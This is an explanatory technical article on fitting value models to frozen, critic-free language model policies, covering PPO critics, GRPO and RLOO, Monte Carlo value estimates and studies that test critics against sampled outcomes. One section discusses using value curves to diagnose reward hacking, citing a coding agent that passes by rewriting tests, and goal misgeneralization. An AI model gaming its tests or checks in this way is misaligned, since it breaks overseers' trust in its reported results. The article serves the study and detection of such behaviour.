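# Value Models Fitted to Frozen Critic-Free Policies, for Search and for Diagnosis

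## Value estimates, critics and training without a critic

A value model is a neural network that predicts how much reward an agent can still expect from its current situation. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to favour the actions that lead to more reward. Developers now train large language models this way, especially on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. On these tasks, a value model predicts the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer.

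The standard training method once fitted a value model, called a critic, alongside the language model and used it to work out which parts of an answer deserved credit. Many newer methods leave out the critic, so training can end without a model that scores partial answers. A researcher can still build one afterwards by freezing the language model's weights, sampling many answers, and fitting a value model to their outcomes. Researchers already do this to help language models find better answers, but it is much less clear whether such a value model also carries information about what the language model learned to aim for.

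### An answer as a sequence of decisions

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model writes in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus every token (a word or piece of a word) written so far. The action is the next token, which is added to the prefix to form the next state. The policy is the probability the model gives each possible next token. The reward is zero until the answer ends, when a checker returns a single number R, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy, starting from either the prompt or a point partway through an answer.

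The state value of a prefix s is the average reward the policy would earn if it carried on from there:

V(s) = E[R | the policy continues from s]

With a right-or-wrong reward this average is a probability of success. The advantage of a token a is the amount by which writing it raises or lowers the state value:

A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

For the last token of an answer, R replaces the next value. V(s) already averages over everything the policy might write next, so the advantages at any one prefix average to zero. Over a whole answer, the advantages add up to R − V(prompt), because the values in between cancel.

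In this example, the prompt is "How many two-digit numbers are divisible by 3 but not by 2?", the correct answer is 15, and each sentence counts as one action. The probabilities are invented.

| What the policy writes | State value afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 0.40 | |
| It restates the question. | 0.40 | 0 |
| "Count the multiples of 3, then take away the multiples of 6." | 0.75 | +0.35 |
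| "From 12 to 99 there are 87 ÷ 3 = 29 multiples of 3." | 0.05 | −0.70 |
| "There are 15 multiples of 6, so the answer is 14." | reward 0 | −0.05 |

The plan in the third row is sound and nearly doubles the chance of success. The next sentence gives the wrong number of multiples (there are 30), and the chance drops sharply. The advantages sum to −0.40, which is the reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.40.

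Real solutions contain jumps of this size. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured them by sampling continuations before and after a step and comparing their success rates. In one solution, the correct step "Choose 2 of the remaining 4" raised the success rate by 0.430. In another, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered it by 0.992. Most steps change the success rate far less. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the typical step in their sample of mathematics problems had little or no advantage over the one before it.

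The value after the miscount is 0.05 rather than zero because the policy might still recount and catch the slip. A policy that habitually checks its arithmetic would have a higher value at the same prefix. State value therefore depends on the policy as well as the text, so a good judge of mathematics can be a bad judge of value. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Bringing Value Models Back* that GPT-5 gave poor estimates of an 8-billion-parameter model's chances of success when it did not know enough about that model.

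### What the critic does in PPO

Policy-gradient training raises or lowers the probability of each sampled token in proportion to some measure of how good it was. The raw reward can serve as this measure, but it is noisy. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy would have earned anyway, reduces the noise. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this leaves the average update unchanged if the baseline depends only on the state, not on the token chosen there.

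Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns its baseline by training a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic is usually a copy of a language model whose output layer yields one number per token, written C(s). In the simplest version, C(s) is fitted by least squares to the reward the answer eventually earned, so the target is 0 for every prefix of a failed answer and 1 for every prefix of a successful one. These targets are crude, but the prediction that minimises squared error over many rollouts is their average, and the average outcome from a prefix is its state value.

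PPO then turns the critic's outputs into advantage estimates. Let δₜ = C(sₜ₊₁) − C(sₜ) be the change in the critic's prediction across token t, with R standing in for the prediction after the last token. The estimate is

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the critic's next prediction counts. At λ = 1 the predictions in between cancel and leave R − C(sₜ), the actual outcome minus the critic's guess.

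Suppose the critic is exact, and an answer contains the good plan from the example but goes on to fail. With λ = 0, the plan's estimated advantage is 0.75 − 0.40 = +0.35, which is correct. With λ = 1, it is 0 − 0.40 = −0.40. The λ = 1 estimate is correct only on average over many answers. Three in four answers with the plan succeed and score +0.60, and one in four fails and scores −0.40, so the mean is +0.35. A low λ therefore reduces noise but relies more on the critic, and an inaccurate critic then pushes the policy in a wrong direction that extra data can't correct.

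### One average per prompt

Training a critic adds to PPO's memory use. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) noted in *Back to Basics* that PPO can keep up to four models in memory at once: the policy, a reference copy of it, the critic and the reward model. They also doubted that language models needed a critic. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so they expected noisy updates to do less harm than in classical reinforcement learning. Since only complete answers earn a reward, they proposed treating the whole answer as a single action. In their PPO runs, reward fell steadily as λ dropped below 1, so relying more on the critic made results worse. The policy-gradient method REINFORCE, in its plain form, beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate. These experiments covered dialogue and summarisation with human preferences as the target, where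 answers are much shorter than today's reasoning traces.

The replacement they favoured is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO. It samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each one the advantage

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (average reward of the other answers)

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward of the whole group from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic is typically as large as the policy, and a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token.

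If the policy answers the example prompt five times and gets two right, the group average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The failed answer above receives −0.5 under RLOO and about −0.82 under GRPO. Every token in it receives the same number, whether it belongs to the sound plan or the miscount. The two methods differ only slightly. Lambert shows that without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage equals RLOO's up to a constant factor.

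This works because other answers containing the same plan tend to succeed, so over enough of them the plan collects positive credit on balance. That credit ends up in the policy's weights, but nothing in critic-free training estimates the value of a particular prefix beyond the prompt. RLOO's baseline, as Kazemnejad and colleagues point out, is in effect an estimate of state value for the prompt alone.

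The approach spread quickly. DeepSeek used GRPO for its large V3 model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls critic-free methods the default in language-model training, whereas critics are the norm in the rest of reinforcement learning.

### Critics come back

Some recent methods still train with a critic. Comparing several answers to one prompt is awkward when each answer is a long session of tool use, because the whole group has to wait for its slowest member. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore returned to one rollout per prompt plus a value model, and report that the agentic training of the open model GLM-5.2 used their method. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, used a critic and one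 sampled answer per prompt to match or beat a group baseline that sampled 16. Their method includes confining the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards. In some runs they also gave the critic the reference answer, which causes no problem at deployment because the critic is discarded after training.

Other researchers have changed the critic. Shan and colleagues have it reason in text before giving a score from 0 to 10. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, train it on only a few widely spaced positions in each answer, because ordinary PPO critics tend to miss how value changes within an answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, use a general-purpose value model that stays frozen while the policy trains. They give it examples of the policy's past results and blend its prediction with the group average. The model predicts a value only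 for the prompt, so it gives no information about how value changes within the answer.

How much a critic helps seems to depend on how many rollouts each update uses. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO over more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally led when each update used few rollouts. On short mathematics problems, GRPO matched or overtook PPO at batches of 256 to 1,024 rollouts, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its critic. On long terminal tasks, GRPO needed 2,048 rollouts, the largest batch tested, with only one training run per setting. Critic-free methods are still being developed. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one rollout per prompt and subtracts the average reward of the whole batch, without even a separate estimate for each prompt.

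So critic-free policies are likely to stay common, and a run that did use a critic may leave none behind.

### Three things that go by the name of critic

Papers use "critic" and "value function" loosely, which causes much confusion. The policy, the reward and the prefix together determine the exact value V(s), which no network computes. Anyone who can run the policy can approximate V(s) by sampling K continuations from the prefix and averaging their rewards. This average is the Monte Carlo value estimate, and its standard error is √(V(1−V)/K). With a hundred continuations from a prefix that has an even chance of success, the standard error is 0.05. Li and colleagues check critics against such estimates, because a critic can fit the single outcomes it trained on and still be wrong about the value.

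A training critic is a network that learns alongside the policy and is used to compute the policy's updates. Each update changes the policy and therefore the exact value of every prefix, so the critic's target keeps moving. Hou and colleagues update their critic twice for every policy update to help it keep up. The critic's errors also alter the policy whose value it has to predict next.

A retrofitted value model is a network trained on the rollouts of a policy whose weights no longer change. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a fixed model with 1.5 billion parameters generate about 2.5 million completions of partial solutions to mathematics problems. They then trained a second network to predict from each partial solution whether the completion would be correct. They note that the best possible fit equals the expected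 reward when the fixed policy completes the answer, which is the exact value. A training critic approximates the same kind of quantity, but its target shifts as the policy changes, while the retrofitted model has a fixed target and never influences the policy it describes.

### Search, diagnosis and two open questions

The established use of a retrofitted value model is value-guided search, which samples several continuations, keeps those with the highest estimated value, and continues from them. The other use is diagnosis, which requires two definitions. The intended reward is what the designers want. The proxy reward is the measurable stand-in that training used, or that the policy came to pursue. Lambert describes the reward signal in training from human feedback as "at best a proxy objective".

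Reward hacking means exploiting a fault in the reward to score highly on the proxy without doing the intended task, as when a coding agent makes the tests pass by rewriting them. Goal misgeneralization means staying capable in new situations while pursuing a different goal from the one that earned the reward. It can happen even when the reward is good, and it shows only when circumstances change. The standard example is an agent in the game CoinRun that learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, rather than to the coin.

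In diagnosis, value estimates plotted along an answer might reveal such a policy, for instance by jumping when the agent opens the test file. Whether they can depends on two questions.

A value model fitted to a critic-free policy after training can't be compared with a critic trained alongside that policy, because no such critic exists and adding one to the run would have produced a different policy. Evidence on whether the two would match has to come from policies that were trained with a critic, or from checking both kinds of network against sampled outcomes.

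It is difficult to use a fitted value model to detect that a policy pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal, because the model learns to predict whatever reward its data recorded. If that reward was the proxy, an answer that exploits the proxy is labeled a success.

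## How a value model is fitted to a frozen policy

The recorded reward enters the fitting at a single point, as a label on each finished answer. The rest is sampling and ordinary supervised training:

1. Freeze the policy's weights, and fix its sampling temperature and maximum answer length too, because a change in either one changes how often the policy succeeds.
2. Sample many rollouts from prompts whose answers a program can check.
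3. Run the checker on each finished rollout and record its reward R.
4. Cut each rollout after every token and attach R to every resulting prefix. A 2,000-token answer yields 2,000 prefixes with the same label.
5. Train a network to predict the label from the prefix.

The network usually has the same design as a PPO critic and gives one number, f(s), for each prefix. Two training losses are common:

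squared error: (f(s) − R)²

cross-entropy: −R log f(s) − (1 − R) log(1 − f(s))

None of the steps depends on how the policy learned, so they suit a policy trained with GRPO as well as any other.

### Why one label per answer is enough

Step 4 looks like a mistake. The failed answer about two-digit numbers contained a sound plan, but the procedure gives both the plan and the miscount that made the answer wrong a label of 0.

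But the plan also turns up in other rollouts, and most of those succeed. Suppose the prefix that ends with the plan occurs in n rollouts, of which k succeed, and the network predicts v there. Its total squared error at that prefix is

k(1 − v)² + (n − k)v²

If n rollouts share a prefix and k of them succeed, with successes labeled 1 and failures 0, the summed squared error of a prediction v at that prefix has derivative 2nv − 2k, which is zero at v = k/n. The cross-entropy, −k log v − (n − k) log(1 − v), is smallest at the same point. If 75 of 100 rollouts succeed, the best prediction is 0.75, even though every label is 0 or 1. The policy samples each continuation independently from the same prefix, so k/n approaches the state value V(s) as n grows.

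Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, proved this for squared error and applied it to guided decoding, in which a scoring model chooses which partial answers the policy should continue. Outcome supervision labels a solution by its final answer, while process supervision labels each step as correct or incorrect. In earlier comparisons, process supervision had worked better for judging complete solutions. Yu and colleagues argued that partial solutions are different, because a network trained on step labels learns to predict whether the text so far is correct, while a network trained on outcomes learns to predict whether the text will lead to a correct final answer. In the example, the sentence that restates the question is correct, so a step-correctness model would score it near 1, although its state value is only 0.40.

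The derivation describes the best fit with unlimited data. In practice, a prefix of several hundred tokens almost never occurs twice, so n is 1 and k/n is either 0 or 1. A network that memorised its training answers would output exactly those values and be useless on new text. A network can approximate V(s) only by giving similar prefixes similar values, so its estimate depends on which prefixes it represents similarly. Copying an answer's label to all 2,000 of its prefixes adds no independent evidence, because every copy records the same outcome.

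The training loss also says little about how accurate the fit is. The expected squared error at a prefix splits into two parts:

(f(s) − V(s))² + V(s)(1 − V(s))

The second part of the expected loss is the variance of the outcome, which no network can remove. At a prefix with an even chance of success, this variance is 0.25. A network whose prediction is off by 0.10 there has an expected loss of 0.26, compared with 0.25 for a perfect network.

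### The Value-Guided Search dataset

Wang and colleagues applied the procedure on a large scale for their value-guided search. They started from 94,000 mathematics problems in the public OpenR1-Math collection and kept the roughly 50,000 whose answers a program could verify. Four reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, together wrote 14 reasoning traces per problem. The researchers cut each trace at four random points and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model continue from each cut to a final answer. This gave 14 × 4 = 56 labelled completions per problem, or 2.8 million in all. They then dropped the tenth or so of problems on which all 56 completions failed, which left 2.5 million completions for 45,000 problems.

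The larger models supply only the openings, so the value is the success rate of the model that completes the answer. If the 32-billion-parameter model writes an opening from which it would succeed nine times in ten but the 1.5-billion-parameter model would succeed three times in ten, the best fit is 0.3, because the labels come from the small model's completions. Wang and colleagues varied the openings so that the network would see a wide range of partial solutions. Their loss appropriately covers only the tokens of the completion, because the text that follows a token in the opening came partly from another model.

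To fit the value function of a particular critic-free policy, one must have that policy write the completions. Other models may write the openings, which helps cover situations the policy seldom reaches by itself. If the fitted value model is later used with a stronger generator, it still estimates the original policy's chances of success, not the stronger model's. For a stronger generator, Wang and colleagues recommend training a new value model on rollouts from similarly capable models.

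Their network classifies each prefix by whether its completion will be correct, incorrect or incomplete. A completion that reaches the length limit counts as incomplete and, like an incorrect one, earns a reward of 0. The value is the probability of the "correct" class. The "incomplete" class matters because up to half of the small model's answers to competition problems reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. A sound but slow approach can therefore have a low value, and the class probabilities show whether the network predicts a wrong answer or an unfinished one.

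For a completion z that is |z| tokens long, the loss is

(1/|z|) × (sum of the cross-entropy at each token of z)

and training minimises its average over completions. Dividing by the length stops long completions from dominating, but it also moves the best fit away from the state value. The k/n argument requires that all examples of a prefix count equally, whatever happens after it, and the length of a completion is one of the things that happen after it. Suppose half the completions from a cut succeed in 4,000 tokens and half fail in 12,000. The successes then weigh three times as much as the failures, and the best fit at the cut is 0.75 instead of 0.50. Wang and colleagues state that the best fit equals the expected reward, but under this loss that is exact only where length and success are unrelated. Their failures often run to the limit, so the estimates probably lean upward. The objective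 that Yu and colleagues used counts every step equally and avoids the problem.

Two choices in building the dataset also affect the fit. The first, removing problems that all 56 completions failed to solve, raises the apparent success rate on hard problems. If each completion of a problem has a 2 percent chance of being correct, the problem passes the filter about 68 percent of the time, and the average success rate among problems that pass is 3 percent. The filter also means that the network never trains on a problem the completing model can't solve, so its estimates for such problems are extrapolations. The second choice, where to cut each trace, is less clear. Wang and colleagues intended to favour early cuts, where outcomes are harder to predict, but their printed formula makes the chance of a cut proportional to the square root of its position. That puts about 65 percent of the cuts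 in the second half of a trace.

Training took 24 hours on 128 GPUs and made five passes over the data. The researchers chose the final version by how well its scores worked as voting weights on one competition, AIME 2024. This criterion favours scores that are useful for voting, which may not be accurate probabilities.

### Several continuations per prefix

With one completion per prefix, each label is a single draw of 0 or 1. Averaging K draws from the same prefix gives a Monte Carlo value estimate with a smaller standard error.

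| Continuations per prefix | Standard error at V = 0.5 | Standard error at V = 0.1 | Highest V with a 5% chance of no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 128 | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.023 |

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels each step using eight continuations written by the mathematics model LLemma-7B. The standard error of the estimated success rate is at most about 18 percentage points. A prefix with a 31 percent chance of success produces eight failures in a row one time in twenty, so eight failures don't show that success is impossible.

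There are two ways to turn the continuations into a label, which *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) sets out as formulas. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and its average over repeated samples is the state value. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds. *Math-Shepherd* trains on hard labels for convenience, since a language model can then learn them as two special tokens that stand for "has potential" and "no potential". But the best fit to hard labels with eight continuations is

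1 − (1 − V)⁸

which is 0.34 for a state value of 0.05, 0.90 for 0.25 and 0.996 for 0.5. It separates hopeless prefixes from possible ones and hardly distinguishes a fair chance from a good one. On the curve for the worked example, the rise from 0.40 to 0.75 after the sound plan would nearly vanish, because the prefix before the plan would already score 0.98.

Compute limits the number of continuations. Wang and colleagues note that a response from a DeepSeek reasoning model typically contains hundreds of line breaks, the usual boundary between steps. Eight continuations at each of 300 steps would mean 2,400 for one response, whereas they sampled four per response. For fitting a network, sampling one continuation at each of many prefixes makes sense on a fixed budget, because the noise averages out across similar prefixes. Checking a particular prefix requires many continuations from that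 prefix.

To test the critics in their work on TPPO, Wang and colleagues used up to 128 continuations at each of nine positions per answer. With 128 continuations, the standard error of a value estimate is at most about 4.4 percentage points. Changes between positions are harder to measure, because the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of up to 6.3 points. Depending on the policy, only 32 to 48 percent of the intervals between neighbouring positions showed a change of more than one standard error. When the chance of success is near 50 percent, it takes about 800 continuations at each position for a 5-point change to equal two standard errors.

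### One network with two outputs

A separate value model is a second network that has to run alongside the policy. In *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021) instead used a single network with two output heads, one for the next token and one for the value. They first trained a translation policy, had it translate each source sentence once, and scored the translations. They then trained a new network on the results. Its policy head learned to reproduce the first policy's probabilities, and its value head learned to predict the final score from every prefix. Because translation scores are graded, they divided the range of scores into 500 intervals. The value head predicted a probability for each interval, and the weighted average was the value. The same method works for any reward that isn't simply right or wrong.

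The shared training made the value head much less prone to overfitting, but it also altered the policy, and the new policy head translated slightly worse than the original. To diagnose a frozen policy, a researcher would have to keep the original weights fixed and train only the value head. The value head is then a kind of probe, because it can use only the information already in the policy's activations.

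Leblond and colleagues also measured where the value network's errors come from. One of their scores, BLEU, compares a translation with a human reference that the network isn't normally given. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.112 when the network was given the source sentence and an unfinished translation, and 0.111 when the translation was finished. Replacing the source sentence with the human reference cut the error to 0.065 for unfinished translations and 0.002 for finished ones. The main difficulty was judging quality without the reference, and having to predict the rest of the translation added almost nothing. A value model for mathematics faces the same difficulty unless it is given the correct answer, as the critic of Qi and colleagues was in some runs. Without the answer, it has to solve part of the problem itself.

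### Value models that serve many policies

Some researchers try to avoid fitting a new value model for every policy by pretraining one model that takes a description of the policy as input. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang et al., 2025) does this with a method called DVPO. The training data are responses from many language models to the same prompts, each with a quality score. The network receives a partial response and a few question-and-answer pairs from the policy, which are meant to show how that policy behaves. It learns by temporal-difference training, in which the target for each prediction is the network's own prediction one token later, or the recorded score at the end of the response. Huang and colleagues then freeze the network and use its estimates in place of a critic while they train a policy.

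Policies trained this way matched or beat PPO and GRPO on three benchmarks of answer quality. The frozen network also scored higher than PPO's critic on held-out responses (68.1 against 60.6 percent with Llama 3 8B). But for such tests the researchers combined the token-level estimates into one score per response, so the result is only weak evidence of whether the value at a given prefix is right for a given policy.

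A finished response is equally good whichever policy wrote it, but the expected reward from a prefix depends on which policy continues it. The argument for a shared model, that rewards hardly depend on the policy, therefore holds only for finished responses. Huang and colleagues offer a proof that training on a reward model with a critic is equivalent to training on a pretrained value model, but the proof assumes that both value estimates are already close to the policy's true values. The question-and-answer pairs are meant to supply the missing information about the policy. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in *V0* that the sample text may not distinguish policies whose responses begin alike. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the frozen model doesn't adapt as the policy changes.

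*V0* replaces the sample text with the policy's record, a list of past prompts marked as solved or failed, and estimates the chance that the policy will solve a new one. The main difficulty in training was that the network could lower its loss by estimating the policy's general ability and ignoring the new prompt, since strong policies solve most prompts and weak ones solve few. Zhang and colleagues added a second loss that compares two prompts under the same record, one solved and one failed, which removes any benefit from knowing the overall success rate. On three policies during GRPO training, they measured how often the model ranked a solved prompt above a failed one. In the first pass over the data it did so 88 to 89 percent of the time, against 64 to 73 percent for an ordinary value model trained along with the policy. Over the whole of training the gap was smaller, at 88 to 91 percent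 against 83 to 90 percent.

The follow-up by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, the frozen value model from the previous section, shows how to combine such a prediction with real rollouts. Let p be the prediction, m the average reward of k rollouts, and rewards be +1 or −1, so that the sampling variance of m is at most 1/k. The baseline is

w·m + (1 − w)·p, where w = D / (D + 1/k) and D = max(0, (m − p)² − 1/k)

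With four rollouts, a gap of 0.5 or less between m and p could be sampling noise, so w is 0 and the method uses the prediction p unchanged. If p is 0.6 and two of the four rollouts succeed, m is 0 and the gap of 0.6 exceeds that limit. Then D is 0.11, w is about 0.31, and the baseline drops to about 0.42. When the disagreement is large enough, the method samples more rollouts before settling on a baseline.

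Both models score only the prompt. DVPO's network scores every token, but it learned from a mixture of policies. Fitting a network to a frozen policy's own completions is still the direct way to get a value curve for that policy.

### Each token as evidence of success

If the reward is right or wrong and the policy is fixed, changes in value have an exact interpretation. The odds of success at a prefix s are V(s)/(1 − V(s)), so a value of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Let s′ be the prefix after the policy adds token a. Bayes' rule gives

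V(s′) = V(s) · P(a | s, success) / P(a | s)

1 − V(s′) = (1 − V(s)) · P(a | s, failure) / P(a | s)

where P(a | s, success) is the probability that a comes next among those continuations of s that eventually succeed. Dividing the first line by the second and taking logarithms gives the identity that Wang and colleagues prove and use in TPPO:

log-odds at s′ − log-odds at s = log [ P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure) ]

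The right-hand side is a log-likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly the appearance of the token points to success over failure.

In the worked example, the sound plan raised the value from 0.40 to 0.75 and the odds from 2/3 to 3, a factor of 4.5. Successful continuations therefore contain the plan at that point 4.5 times as often as failed ones. The miscount cut the odds from 3 to 1/19, so failed continuations contain it 57 times as often as successful ones.

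Changes in log-odds and advantages can rank the same tokens differently. A token that raises the value from 0.50 to 0.51 and one that raises it from 0.98 to 0.99 both have an advantage of 0.01, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.04 and the second roughly doubles them. When the value is near 0 or 1, its curve can therefore look flat even where the text contains strong evidence about the outcome. Plotting log-odds makes the effect of that evidence visible.

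The identity holds only for a fixed policy, so it applies to a frozen model but to a policy in training only between updates. It also requires values strictly between 0 and 1. TPPO builds the identity into its critic, which outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum into a probability. Each token's output therefore acts as a change in log-odds, though the only training label is still the final outcome. The same design would work for a retrofitted value model. However, Wang and colleagues note that the identity applies to the true values and doesn't guarantee that the learned changes match the true likelihood ratios. Checking whether they match requires sampling continuations.

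## Training critics and later-fitted value models checked against sampled outcomes

Training critics and later-fitted value models can both be checked against Monte Carlo value estimates. Four studies of language models check value predictions this way. All four test PPO-style critics, and two include critics trained on a frozen policy, which is close to fitting a value model after policy training.

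### The level of value and its changes

A value curve's level is accurate if its prediction at each prefix is close to the sampled success rate, and its changes are accurate if it rises and falls where the sampled rate does. Diagnosis depends mostly on the changes, because a plot of value along an answer is used to find where the value jumps.

A value model can predict the level of the value much more easily than its change over a step, since some prompts are easier for a policy than others. Suppose the value rises from 0.85 to 0.95 over one step of an easy problem, and from 0.05 to 0.15 over one step of a hard one. A network that predicts 0.9 at both prefixes of the easy problem and 0.1 at both prefixes of the hard one accounts for more than 98 percent of the variance in value across the four prefixes, but it predicts no change over either step.

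Training does little to correct small errors in predicted value, because the variance of the outcome dominates the loss. Missing a shift of 0.05 in value adds only 0.0025 to the expected squared error.

### Critics trained alongside the policy

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeekMath with PPO on competition problems and sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step to estimate its reference value. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of that value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65 percent. Their own method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with the average outcome of nine continuations, which was 70 to 90 percent accurate throughout. The critic made some large errors, often giving high values to prefixes from which the policy nearly always failed and low values to prefixes from which it nearly always succeeded.

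The usual check on a critic is explained variance, the share of the variation in the reference values that its predictions account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9, which Kazemnejad and colleagues took as the sign of a well-trained critic. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the step with the highest sampled value. For most of training it did so about as often as a random choice would, one time in five. Noise in the reference can't be the whole explanation, because the nine-continuation averages were usually highest for the best step.

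The critic's error also grew over the course of an answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the opening steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memorization, while later steps vary too much. Their sampled estimates became more accurate towards the end, because the policy has fewer ways to continue once it has written most of an answer.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a better training loss in *Start Classifying*. Their categorical critic predicts a probability for each of 101 value intervals and takes the weighted average, much like the value head that Leblond and colleagues used for translation. They compared it with a squared-error critic on 7,680 prefixes from the AIME 2024 competition, again with 256 continuations each. The squared-error critic overestimated sampled values near 0 and underestimated those near 1. The categorical critic's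 Brier score (a mean squared error for probability forecasts) was 19.4 percent lower. Most of the improvement came from prefixes with a sampled value below one half, where the categorical critic scored 0.121 and the squared-error critic 0.296.

A lower Brier score doesn't mean that a critic separates good answers from bad ones more sharply. Zhou and colleagues report average advantages, computed with λ = 1 as the reward minus the prediction, so the average predictions follow by subtraction:

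| Critic | Average prediction on failed answers | Average prediction on successful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Categorical | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The categorical critic's predictions differ by only 0.08 between failed and successful answers, against 0.18 for the other critic. This only hints that the categorical critic separates them less well, since the two critics may have scored answers from different policies, and Zhou and colleagues also found that the categorical critic stayed close to the sampled values across their whole range. They see the similar size of its advantages for successes and failures as a point in its favour, but a critic that predicted 0.5 everywhere would achieve the same balance.

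The TPPO study has the most direct test of whether a critic tracks changes in value. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with PPO. After 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 policy updates, they had the current policy write eight answers to each of the same 64 training prompts. They marked nine positions in every answer, at 10 percent, 20 percent and so on up to 90 percent of its length, and allotted 128 continuations to each position. This gave 4,096 intervals between neighbouring positions at each checkpoint. They left out intervals where the sampled value did not change, and counted how often in the rest the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the sampled value.

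It did so 50.34 percent of the time at the first examination and 45.91 percent at the last. Random guessing would rarely score that far below 50 percent on the one to two thousand intervals that counted by then, so the late critic's changes seem to have gone in the opposite direction from the sampled ones more often than not.

The false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the sampled value by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. With λ = 1, the advantage at one position minus the advantage at a later one equals the change in the critic's prediction between them. PPO therefore gave the false claim slightly more credit than the text after it, when, based on the sampled values, it should have given far less.

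A critic's curve can also look convincing. Zhou and colleagues plot the categorical critic's predictions on a problem about number bases. The predictions stay moderate while the setup is sound and fall sharply once the answer relies on an incomplete list of cases, as a good value curve should. However, the plot doesn't include sampled values for comparison, and a single answer is little evidence of how often this happens.

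### Critics fitted to a policy that stands still

The critic's moving target could explain some of these failures. Two tests removed that difficulty by holding the policy fixed.

In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a PPO critic on rollouts generated in advance from a frozen Qwen2.5-1.5B. They measured mean absolute error against the average outcome of 20 continuations, using a test set of about 5,000 prefixes from roughly 1,000 mathematics problems. The critic's error was 0.161 on unseen data and 0.152 on its training data, compared with 0.164 for the baseline, GRPO's group average over 40 rollouts. The critic's predictions clustered tightly around the group average, so in effect it had learned little beyond how hard each problem was.

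Averaging 20 continuations gives only a rough estimate of a prefix's true value. When the chance of success is 50%, even the exact value would differ from that estimate by about 0.09 on average, so the methods' true errors are smaller than these scores. The comparison between methods still holds, because the noise affects all of them.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in five subject areas. Here they scored the critic on its own training data, which makes it look more accurate than it is. The table also includes their own method, Hista, which does not train a network. It averages the rewards of the rollouts whose hidden states (the policy's internal activations) are most similar to those at the prefix, giving closer matches more weight.

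| Subject area | Group average | Fitted critic | Hista | Two fresh continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number-heavy mathematics | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.133 |
| General mathematics | 0.208 | 0.187 | 0.145 | 0.160 |
| Science | 0.215 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.188 |
| General questions | 0.202 | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.139 |
| Programming | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.119 | 0.113 |

Estimates from two continuations per prefix were more accurate than the fitted critic in every area, so sampling is much better for finding the value of a few particular prefixes. A fitted network is useful when there are too many prefixes to sample from, as in search. Hista shows that the rollouts contained more information about value than the critic extracted. Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler method, Numca, which groups rollouts by the numbers that have appeared in them so far. It had the lowest error of any method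 without fresh sampling on the number-heavy problems, at 0.132, but was hardly better than the group average in three of the other four areas.

To test the changes under a fixed policy, Wang and colleagues froze the actor in the Qwen3-8B-Base mathematics task and trained three critics on it. The table gives the share of intervals where each critic got the direction of the change right, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The last column includes only the intervals where the sampled change exceeded one standard error.

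| Critic and loss | All nonzero changes | Changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.51% (49.15 to 51.79) | 51.19% (49.57 to 52.69) |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.70% (49.29 to 52.13) | 51.14% (49.54 to 52.74) |
| Cumulative, cross-entropy | 52.71% (51.67 to 53.77) | 53.94% (52.59 to 55.33) |

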